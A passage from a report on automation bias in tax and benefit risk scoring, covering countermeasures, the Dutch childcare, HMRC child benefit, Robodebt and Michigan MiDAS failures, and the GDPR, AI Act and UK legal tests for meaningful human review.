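| Cases sent to audit | 87 | 52 |
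| Hit rate | 66% | 81% |

If the office can carry out only 50 audits, the sceptical officer's list produces about 40 hits and the trusting officer's about 33. With 90 audits, the trusting officer's list produces 57 hits and the sceptical officer's only 42. How sceptical officers should be therefore depends partly on how many audits the office can carry out.

### Countermeasures

#### Judging the case before seeing the score

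The pathology experiment suggests that this measure does not fully prevent over-reliance. Its experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's advice and still abandoned 38 correct answers. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it does not show whether estimating first reduced over-reliance.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which most participants asked to oversee an AI that graded tests began by regrading every test themselves. That gives an independent check but saves no time. A tax office could have its officers judge one return in ten before they see the score, and use the results to decide whether they need to do so more often.

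#### Showing reasons and uncertainty

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019) compared two models. A fairly simple model for value-added tax refunds raised the share of checked returns with errors from 17% to 34%, worth about €60 million a year. The income tax model was less effective because it did not show specifically where the errors were, so inspectors still had to go through the returns by hand. The two taxes differ in other ways, but the comparison is rare evidence from a tax authority that a score without reasons is of limited use.

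Reasons can also mislead. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. The hotline staff in Allegheny County saw a score without reasons and went back to the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing staff the model's inputs might have exposed the fault in the score, but might also have persuaded them that they didn't need to look further. A reason that directs the officer to a document, such as "card receipts exceed declared income", is therefore safer than one that only describes the model's reasoning.

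Showing uncertainty takes little effort, but there is little evidence that it reduces over-reliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing reviewers a system's confidence and limits when they decide, but this is advice rather than a test result. A message such as "Six in ten returns like this one had errors" at least reminds the officer that four did not. The authority should also state how many past cases the figure is based on, because the margin of error around 60% is about 28 percentage points either way with 12 cases and less than 1 with 12,000.

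#### Test cases with known answers

An authority can change the scores of some closed cases, mix closed cases into the queue, and count how many wrong flags officers drop. This imitates the Allegheny fault without endangering anyone, provided that no test case can lead to a letter or an audit. It measures over-reliance directly and shows officers errors they don't see in ordinary work. The review that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that people stay more alert when a system's accuracy is less consistent.

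In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who began with three wrong suggestions were no better at catching later errors than those who began with three right ones, so a few planted mistakes may not change officers' habits. If officers see too many, they may start to reject the model's good flags, so the test set should also include correct flags.

The correct answers to test cases also have to be certain. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it is hard to tell whether automation bias has distorted a decision when the correct outcome is open to dispute. Cases decided on bank records are better test material than disputes about whether an expense was reasonable. Scores for individual officers will be imprecise. An officer who rejects 14 of 20 wrong flags has a success rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, so the results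 are more useful for judging an office than a person.

#### Training

Practice with feedback has the best support, at least for reading images. *Automated comparison of X-ray images for cargo scanning* (Visser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2016) reports that Dutch and Swiss customs officers took part in a study of simulator training for cargo X-rays. Open Access Government (2016) reports that screeners who trained weekly on the simulator detected significantly more and became faster. CASRA developed the underlying training system, so an independent trial would be more convincing. The training also taught officers how to read images, which is a different skill from knowing when to distrust software.

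A lecture on automation bias is unlikely to help much. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training but do not prove one. Preserving the skills that the Allegheny staff had is more promising. New officers could spend their first months screening returns without scores, and experienced ones could do so for a day each month, using closed cases so that they learn the outcome immediately.

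#### Rotation

Rotation has the weakest evidence of these measures. The argument for it is that people who deal only with offenders come to suspect everyone, a risk the Tax Ombudsman describes in enforcement teams. A new officer may also question a label that a predecessor took for granted, but only if the label is not passed on with the file. According to one submission to the Ombudsman, the wording of old notes can carry assumptions into later decisions when cases change hands.

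Moving staff also wastes experience, which officers need in order to recognise a wrong score. It may be enough to pass a long-running case to a second officer who reads the current evidence before the old notes.

#### Written reasons for agreeing

Many systems ask officers for a reason only when they override a flag, which makes agreement the easier choice. This is likely to reduce overrides, since participants in an experiment by Beck and colleagues corrected the AI less when each correction took extra work. Staff in Allegheny County still declined about a third of the calls labelled mandatory, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. But the extra work probably discourages officers whose doubts are real but hard to prove.

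Asking officers for a reason whether they accept or override a flag removes this imbalance, and the IRS already asks this of its classifiers. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which social accountability, or having to answer to others for a decision, reduced automation bias. But none of these studies tested written reasons for agreeing, and a busy officer can satisfy the rule by typing "high score".

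A better rule requires the officer's reason to include a fact from the file other than the score. For the plumber, "card receipts exceed declared income by $14,000" would pass and "high-risk return" would not. An officer who cannot find such a fact has good reason to drop the flag.

Officers will give honest written reasons only if they can safely disagree with the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a system should not harm people's careers where managers measure staff by the number of cases they process. Small bonuses are unlikely to have the same effect. Beck and colleagues offered the most accurate tenth of participants an extra 75 pence, which made no difference. Managers can do more by changing how they respond to a missed fraud. If the officer's note gave a reason that was sensible at the time, the manager should use the case to improve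 the model and not hold it against the officer.

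## Recognising cases in which human review failed

Reviewing every flag does not protect people from wrong ones if officers lack the evidence, time or authority to reject them. Official inquiries and reviews have documented four large failures. In the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, officers reviewed the flags but could not catch many of the errors. In Australia and the US state of Michigan, the authorities removed most of the human checking.

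All four cases concern benefits, not tax audits or customs inspections. They are still relevant because tax administrations ran the Dutch and British systems and the Australian one used tax records. Only the Dutch system was a model that learned from past cases, while the others matched records or applied fixed rules. Benefit flags also cause harm faster than most audit flags, since a family can lose income while an officer is still checking the flag.

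### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit refunds part of what parents pay for formal childcare. About 583,000 households received it, according to the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The benefits service, which then belonged to the tax administration, wronged tens of thousands of parents, often by demanding large repayments for small mistakes.

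From April 2013 to November 2019, a risk classification model scored applications for childcare and rent benefit every month. The Dutch finance ministry explained how it worked in a letter to parliament (*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Scores ran from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05, and officers reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. Staff trained the model on applications that officers had already judged correct or incorrect. They later added the results for applications the model had selected and for some drawn at random.

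One indicator raised the score of applicants without Dutch nationality, though never enough to cause a review on its own. The service removed it in 2018 and 2019 as it lost its power to predict errors. A later letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), adds that the age of a person's citizen number also reflected nationality, because it showed how long someone had lived in the country. Officers reviewed about 79,000 people between 2014 and 2019, and single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented.

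According to the 2021 letter, the officers knew neither an application's score nor why it had been selected. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) criticised this as a "black box". The officers could tell that every application in the queue was considered suspect, but they were given no reason that they could check. Some may have seen scores, however, because according to the 2022 letter, a screening team received them and could pass them on to manual reviewers and fraud investigators.

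An officer could ask the parent for documents and then approve, raise, cut or stop the benefit. Until the end of 2019, the service applied the law strictly, so an officer could stop and reclaim childcare benefit because some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of her own share of the costs. A hypothetical parent who received €10,000 and left €100 of her share unpaid could have to repay all €10,000. New applicants also received no payment until the review ended, which sometimes took months.

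The benefits service later studied what happened to the people its model had selected, in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, and officers cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of those applications. About 5,500 of the people selected were officially recognised as victims of the scandal. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The 5,500 figure is from an earlier count, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most victims came to the service's attention in other ways.

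#### Harms from the model and harms from the law

The model influenced who faced a check, while the law and office practice determined what the check did to them.

| Harm | Main source |
|---|---|
| More checks on people with low incomes or without Dutch nationality | Model |
| Months without a first payment | Decision to withhold payment until the review ended |
| Large repayments for small errors | Law and its strict application |
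| Benefit stopped because papers were missing or the service had lost them | Office practice |
| No personal payment plan after a finding of intent or gross negligence | Policy |

To separate these causes, the benefits service compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 selected in other ways. It found no sign that officers treated the model's cases more harshly. For childcare benefit, the comparison files came mostly from parents with high benefit payments, whom the service assumed to be risky. Excluding the groups sampled because they were victims, 146 of the 500 childcare files selected by the model belonged to people later recognised as victims, compared with 145 of the 500 comparison files.

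This supports the view that strict rules harmed parents regardless of how the service had selected them. However, the study sampled equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and raised benefits from both groups, so it cannot show which selection method led to more stopped benefits. It also did not examine whether any decision was right, so both groups may have been treated equally unfairly. The comparison group for rent benefit was also unsuitable.

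The files show how officers' procedures added to the harm. By law, the service had to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for lack of information. In the childcare cases selected by the model, 221 parents did not reply fully to a request for information, and the service sent a reminder to only 71 of them. In some procedures, it stopped the benefit on the same day it sent the reminder. Officers could also mark a person for special treatment, which sent every later change to manual review. They had no clear instructions on when to use this mark, and applied it in 233 of the 600 model-selected childcare files and 186 of the 600 comparison files.

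Officers counted missing papers and trivial shortfalls as errors, so a manager who saw only that 60% to 70% of reviews ended in a cut would have wrongly thought the model excellent. The results also went back to the model as training examples, so it could learn to find people who struggled with paperwork, a risk that GAO also identified in US audits by letter. Randomly selected cases would not have corrected this, because officers judged them by the same strict rules.

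#### How the Dutch errors surfaced

A deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator in 2013. After the service explained it, the deputy ombudsman replied that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The service evaluated the model's technical performance and financial results but, according to the 2021 letter, did not properly examine who the model was selecting until late 2019, when it presented the traits of the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare cases to an advisory committee. In July 2020, the data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the finance ministry.

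The service had stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the officers to handle objections and complaints. It abolished the model in July 2020 for breaching data protection rules. In 2021, it tried a different method on 500 rent benefit applications. Officers using that method know why an application was selected and tell the applicant.

Compensation has taken much longer. Recognised parents received an average of about €40,400 in the main assessment, and many are claiming further damages. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the government may miss its target for the end of 2027. A foundation that handles many of these claims completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675. In parliamentary questions titled *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti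 (2026) cite a ruling published on 25 November 2026 that holds the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

### The UK child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) investigates how HMRC tried to find claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office, which oversees the border, matched claimants to airline passenger records and flagged those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks.

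The records covered planned trips, including ones that people later cancelled. They also left out trains and ferries, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland often looked absent because they had flown home to Dublin and crossed the land border.

HMRC knew that the travel data could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, it sent the Home Office details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and experienced staff then checked the matches against payroll tax records for signs of a job in the UK. If they found one, HMRC took no further action against the family. When HMRC rolled the scheme out more widely in August 2025, it dropped this check from the start of the process.

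| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before suspension | After suspension, in a simpler form |
| Travel records searched | Past 12 months | Past 5 years |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise found eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

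Staff in the rollout could see the travel match and a few basic facts, such as whether the claimant had died or was already under investigation. HMRC also held the payroll records, but it moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. Operational and policy staff made that decision at a workshop in May 2025, with no senior official responsible for the project and no formal assessment of the risks. The longer search period was accidental, and HMRC discovered it only after the rollout had begun.

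HMRC staff suspended child benefit as soon as they opened a case, then gave the claimant a month to prove residence. HMRC told the National Audit Office that a member of staff, not a computer, made each decision to suspend. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that an internal paper argued suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us".

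#### How much the missing check explains

HMRC suspended 23,794 claims and eventually cleared 14,156 of them, or 59%. The payroll check accounted for 5,327 of the cleared claims, about 38%. Even if HMRC had restored that check at the start, more than 8,000 eligible families would still have been left without payments, unless experienced staff had found more signs of employment than the simpler check did.

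Even in the pilot, after a payroll check and screening by experienced staff, 1,411 of the 3,656 families whose payments HMRC suspended (39%) turned out to be eligible. HMRC regarded the pilot as a success because 61% were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. The larger mistake was to stop payments on such an unreliable flag before hearing from the family.

The 59% is uncertain. HMRC ends the benefit of people who don't reply, so the ineligible group probably includes some who were still in the UK. In January 2026, Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported 5,600 open cases in which claimants had not responded and HMRC deemed them to have left. But HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which may have cleared some who had moved abroad. HMRC also corrected recording errors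 in its early figures, according to a summary of the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

#### How the British errors surfaced

The earliest warning was a rise in claimants' phone calls, from 132 in the week of 15 September 2025 to 2,156 in the week of 13 October. HMRC's main performance measures, such as the number of non-compliant claims and the losses prevented, could not reveal distress among eligible families. Its complaint figures covered all child benefit claims and showed no increase.

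Journalists at The Detail and the Guardian then exposed the suspensions. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* reports that one family received a letter in October 2025 about a holiday in Portugal that it had booked for October 2023 and cancelled because of illness. The pilot's 12-month search would not have gone back that far. The BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reports that members of parliament called HMRC's approach "cavalier" and that HMRC's chief executive apologised.

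HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October, trained the temporary staff to do a simple payroll check, and by mid-November had restored the 5,327 payments that it cleared. As of April 2026, it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it put the payroll check back at the start and gave families at least a month to reply before any suspension. It also added sea and rail records and asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four. It opened only 50 cases a week at first, and a separate team checked all of them. The National Audit Office still supports using travel data. HMRC estimates that the flawed rollout saved £60 million, though it had expected £128 million in the first year.

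### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. The scheme, widely known as Robodebt, compared the annual income employers reported to the tax office with the income recipients reported every fortnight. According to passages of the official inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, there were 866,857 possible overpayments for three financial years.

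The comparison relied on averaging, which fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of $26,000, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. Spreading $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was unemployed.

An officer with her payslips would have seen the mistake. Before Robodebt, according to barnoldlaw (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required employers to give details of each payment. At that rate, 866,857 cases would have taken about 43 years. The department instead relied mainly on tax data to determine income and left recipients to disprove the debt. A lawyer quoted in LSJ, a law society journal,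 says the scheme "effectively shifted the onus" of proof to them.

Some versions of the scheme involved staff. BTW Media describes a manual version in 2015, an online one from 2016 and later changes that involved more staff. But an officer who checks only that the averaging was done correctly will approve a false debt. The officer needs to see the payslips and have permission to cancel the debt when the payslips contradict the average.

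The Australian government had to repay about 400,000 people over the Robodebt scheme, according to *The Robodebt Scandal* in the trade publication CDOTrends. The error was public knowledge long before that. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme was heavily criticised by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. One recipient, Deanna Amato, took a test case to the Federal Court, which found the scheme unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy.

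The Australian Government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also found that the ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had done nothing effective to hinder the scheme. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* describes a resulting proposal that agencies let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms.

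### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013, after a recession had left the agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015.

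Michigan's unemployment agency decided many fraud cases through its automated system, MiDAS, without an officer seeing them. MiDAS replaced human adjudicators, a lawyer for unemployed workers told Michigan Public (2015), and until August 2015 it could find someone guilty of fraud without human review. Some people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The agency has acknowledged that the automated process falsely accused about 20,000 people, according to GovTech.

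A state review found that 93% of the fraud findings it examined were wrong, but it examined only some of the 53,633 cases. GovTech reports that the agency also reviewed about 28,000 findings made with some human involvement and found a lower but still significant error rate. This is rare evidence on how the same system performed with and without staff, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Some human involvement seems to have reduced errors, but not nearly enough to make the findings reliable.

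Lawyers, local journalists and politicians drew attention to the errors, and the state auditor found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. The agency said it would have employees double-check the system's findings from autumn 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). The people affected waited almost nine years for a settlement.

### Warning signs for an auditor

An auditor can look for five commonly suggested signs that human review failed. The four cases support some of these signs much better than others.

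| Sign | Netherlands | UK | Robodebt | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total agreement with flags | No | Yes, when suspending payments | Little checking to disagree | No reviewer in automated cases |
| Seconds per case | Not known | Not known | Not known | No review time in automated cases |
| No access to reasons | Yes | No, but evidence was missing | Evidence was missing | Poor explanations to the accused |
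| Burden of proof on the citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeals that do not reach the model's owners | Partly | Partly | Yes | Probably |

#### Near-total agreement with flags

Dutch officers left the benefit unchanged or raised it in at least 30% of the cases the model flagged. This looks like independent judgement, so their rate of agreement with the flags would not have exposed the failure, which was in the standard they applied to the remaining cases.

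In the UK, whether review looks independent depends on which decision the auditor measures. Staff eventually cleared 59% of the claimants, which suggests independent review, but they had already suspended every one of those claims. An auditor should therefore measure agreement at the first decision that harms the person, which in a tax authority may be freezing a refund. If agreement is high at that point, a second officer can recheck a random sample with the full records to see whether the flags were simply good.

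#### Seconds per case

The inquiries did not report how long officers spent on each case, so time per case is untested here as a sign of failed review. An auditor can still estimate whether officers had enough time to review cases carefully. HMRC opened 5,240 cases in the week of 20 October 2025, compared with 268 in the week of 8 September. If a payroll check takes ten minutes, 5,240 checks need about 873 hours, or 25 people working 35 hours a week. An authority that cannot show it had that many people probably skipped or rushed the checks.

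Robodebt fails the same test at the planning stage, because the department planned to process 43 years' worth of manual reviews. Computer logs of how long each file stayed open are also useful, but a short time does not prove carelessness, since an officer may need only seconds to reject a flag based on an out-of-date bankruptcy.

#### No access to reasons

Checking whether officers knew the reason for a flag is not enough to tell whether their review worked. Dutch officers did not know why the model had selected an application. Although British officers knew exactly why they had a case, their review still failed because they did not check the payroll record that could have contradicted the flag.

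The auditor should ask for ten recent cases and find out what evidence the officer looked at in each, other than the flag. An officer who saw only the data that had produced the flag could catch a typing error but not a fact missing from the data, such as a cancelled holiday. The auditor should also read the letter sent to the citizen. In Michigan, people accused of fraud did not get a clear enough explanation to defend themselves, so they could not supply the missing facts either.

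#### The burden of proof moved to the citizen

This sign appears in all four cases, but it needs careful use because tax authorities routinely and reasonably ask people for evidence. Asking the plumber for her mileage log does not mean that review has failed. The danger is that the authority acts before she answers or treats her silence as proof.

The amount of evidence people are asked to provide also matters. In the first British rollout, travellers to most European countries received a 14-page letter with 73 questions, and HMRC had not tested the form on anyone. An auditor can count how many adverse decisions rest only on a missing reply, and check whether the authority already held the answer. HMRC asked people to prove that they lived in the UK when its own records showed that thousands of them worked there. The Australian department had the power to ask employers for payment details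 but left recipients to get them.

#### Appeals that never reach the model's owners

Few people may appeal even when many decisions are wrong. Dutch applicants filed only about 3,700 formal objections after the model's 93,000 selections, a rate of 4%. In the benefits service's sample of 600 model-selected childcare files, 67 people objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than others, and the sample does not represent all applications. Even so, a success rate of 69% should have led someone to examine the original decisions.

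Michigan's results were worse. According to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, and poor notice kept many people from appealing in time. A low appeal rate can therefore mean that people did not know they could appeal.

Every month, the people who maintain the model should receive the number of successful appeals for each reason for flagging. Totals for a whole department are not enough. At HMRC, calls about the travel checks rose sixteenfold in four weeks while complaints about child benefit as a whole barely moved. These figures should also go to someone with the authority to stop the system, since Robodebt continued for almost three years after its faults became public.

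#### Checks that disappear when a system grows

Another sign, which may be easier to find than any of these, is that the authority removed or weakened an existing human check to handle more cases with the staff available. This happened in the UK, where HMRC moved its payroll check, in Australia, which stopped routinely contacting employers, and in Michigan, which replaced its adjudicators.

An auditor can compare the process senior officials approved with the one staff now follow, step by step, and ask who agreed to each difference. The board that approved HMRC's data sharing had seen the pilot's results, but HMRC did not tell it that the payroll check would move. A hit rate measured with experienced staff and a full set of checks is weak evidence of how accurate the same flags will be without them. If a check has disappeared, the authority should run a new pilot before it stops anyone's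 payments.

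## Meeting the legal tests for human involvement

A review that misses most errors can still be lawful, because most legal rules depend on whether a person with real power took part in the decision, and few depend on how often that person was right. An officer's involvement can also have opposite effects under different rules. Under EU data protection law, it can remove a taxpayer's protection against automated decisions, while under US penalty law it can mean that a supervisor must approve the penalty.

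### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated decisions about people. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone or something has taken a decision about an individual.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them significantly.

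Such a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a national law that allows it and includes safeguards.

An authority cannot avoid the second condition just by having an officer sign the decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* (Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne, 2025) explains that a tick-box exercise does not count as human involvement. An officer who approves the plumber's audit after reading only her score would therefore fail the test.

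The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a plumber who trades in her own name can rely on Article 22, but a company she trades through cannot.

#### When a score counts as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it grants or refuses a contract, according to the National Law Review. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when they decide on loans. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied information and that the banks took the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

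The ruling closed a legal gap in which a bank could not explain how the agency had calculated a score, and the agency could say that it had not refused anyone a loan.

A tax risk score looks similar if officers almost always follow it. Hamburg's data protection commissioner read the ruling broadly on the day it came out and, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, linked it to AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make. But two questions remain open for a score that only triggers an audit.

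One question is whether an audit affects the taxpayer seriously enough to meet the legal condition. Nobody in the SCHUFA case disputed that refusing credit was serious, so the ruling gives little guidance on milder effects. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues think selection for an audit certainly meets the condition. That seems right for a field audit lasting months, but less clear for a letter asking for one receipt. The condition is much easier to meet if the flag also freezes a refund. An EU authority that stopped payments after every match, as HMRC did with child benefit, would have trouble arguing that its flags differ from SCHUFA's scores.

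The other question is what "draws strongly" means when officers have their own reasons to agree with the score. Suppose officers open audits on 97 of 100 flagged returns. If colleagues who read the same returns without scores would select 90 of them, the score has changed little. If they would select only 40, the score is strongly influencing the decisions. This comparison gives an authority evidence to answer the question, which the 97% agreement rate alone does not.

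#### Exceptions for tax authorities

Even fully automated audit selection can be lawful if national law permits it and protects taxpayers. Section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code allows automated risk management on four conditions. The system must send enough randomly chosen cases to officials for full examination (exploration), officials must examine the cases it flags, officials must be able to select other cases themselves (upward overrides), and the authority must regularly check that the system works. A 2020 Italian decree sets a simpler rule, under which the inspector sees the score but must decide "autonomously" whether to audit.

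Article 23 of the GDPR also lets countries restrict people's rights, including the right to an explanation, where this is necessary and proportionate to protect taxation. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues think tax authorities probably rely on this exception to keep their risk models secret. German law expressly forbids publishing details that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 by removing what AK Europa (2026) calls a general ban on exclusively automated decisions. A compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

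#### What review cannot cure

An officer's review does not make a model's unlawful use of data lawful. Dutch officers reviewed the benefit applications that the risk model selected, but the data protection authority still imposed a €2.75 million fine, partly because the model used nationality when a less intrusive indicator would have worked.

Courts have also struck down risk systems without examining what officers did with the flags. SyRI, a Dutch system, combined records from many agencies to find possible tax and social security fraud. In 2020, the Hague District Court found that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The law did not disclose the risk model or how the data related to the risk, so people could not defend themselves against a risk report. In 2021, Slovakia's Constitutional Court ruled against eKasa, which scored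 businesses using data from their cash registers. The law allowed the tax authority to collect the data but did not clearly allow an algorithm to process it.

Nezhad Nisi and colleagues argue that both countries could have satisfied the Convention by passing clearer laws and, in the Dutch case, by checking for discrimination. If they are right, a risk system could pass this test and still select many innocent people for audit.

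### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, with the heaviest duties on those it classes as *high-risk*. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
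- stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires proof that overseers resist automation bias. A provider could satisfy much of Article 14 with good explanations, warnings and an override button, even if officers rarely press it.

#### Why most audit flags fall outside

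Recital 59 of the Act states that AI systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but is not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the same principle to customs duties, tariffs and compliance checks that are not punitive. They give the example of a system that helps customs officers judge whether goods crossing a border break rules such as those on food safety or intellectual property. Such a system is not high-risk unless it also detects criminal offences and falls within one of the listed law enforcement uses.

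Tax evasion makes that line hard to draw, because the same false return can lead to a bill or a prosecution. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues reject the reading that every tax risk model is high-risk on the grounds that nobody can know in advance which of its flags will turn out to be crimes. They argue that this reading would leave recital 59 with almost no effect, and point out that a model can detect a possible underpayment but not the intent that makes it a crime.

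Their argument is persuasive for a general audit model but weaker for one meant to find suspects for a criminal investigation unit. The test is the system's intended purpose, so an authority should keep its manuals, contracts and training material consistent with the purpose it claims. How national law classifies an offence may not settle the matter, because the draft guidelines refer to European case law under which a court also looks at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A heavy surcharge that a country treats as administrative could therefore count as criminal.

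According to the European Commission, involving an officer does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list. Human involvement matters only when a provider claims an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, and systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

The exclusion for tax administration also does not cover benefits that a tax authority pays. A model like the Dutch childcare one would be high-risk, because the high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits.

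#### Dates now in force

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as law enforcement and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already in use when the duties start | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

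The last row covers systems whose design does not change significantly. For example, a benefits model launched in November 2027 could run until August 2030 without meeting the duties, but a major redesign in 2028 would make them apply sooner. The draft guidelines are not binding, though Jones Day expects regulators to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

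### UK data protection and tax powers

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an authority must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can define meaningful involvement more closely by regulation.

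The new rules are looser than the EU's. An authority may generally make significant automated decisions, though the limits are tighter when those decisions use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if an officer was meaningfully involved, which gives the authority a reason to describe a cursory review as meaningful.

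#### Powers written for an officer

UK tax law contains a separate test, because many of its powers depend on what an officer thinks. Nathwani (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, gives examples from the Taxes Management Act 1970. An officer can correct a return if they have "reason to believe" that something in it is wrong, and a notice closing an enquiry must state the officer's opinion on whether the return needs amending. A computer can predict that a return is wrong, but it probably cannot hold an opinion.

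Parliament tried to settle the role of computers with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which allows HMRC to do anything an officer can do under tax law, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". Nezhad Nisi and colleagues read this as allowing a computer to start an audit. They add that a tribunal had already accepted in *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019) that HMRC could automate some decisions.

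The Court of Appeal took a narrower view in *Marano v HMRC* (2024). Lady Justice Asplin wrote that "Section 103 is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". Both sides agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves, so the remark may not bind a later court deciding the question. Nathwani recommends new legislation to put HMRC's power beyond doubt.

For now, HMRC's legal position is secure when a model flags a return and an officer decides what to do with it. The risk is greatest where the law requires the officer to hold a belief or opinion and the officer has only adopted the model's score. A tribunal could then ask the officer what was wrong in the return and when they reached that view, and citing the system's high-risk rating would be a poor answer.

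#### Judicial review of over-reliance

Taxpayers can also use judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, to challenge how an officer reached a decision. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, identify three existing grounds that could apply, although courts had not yet used them against automation bias.

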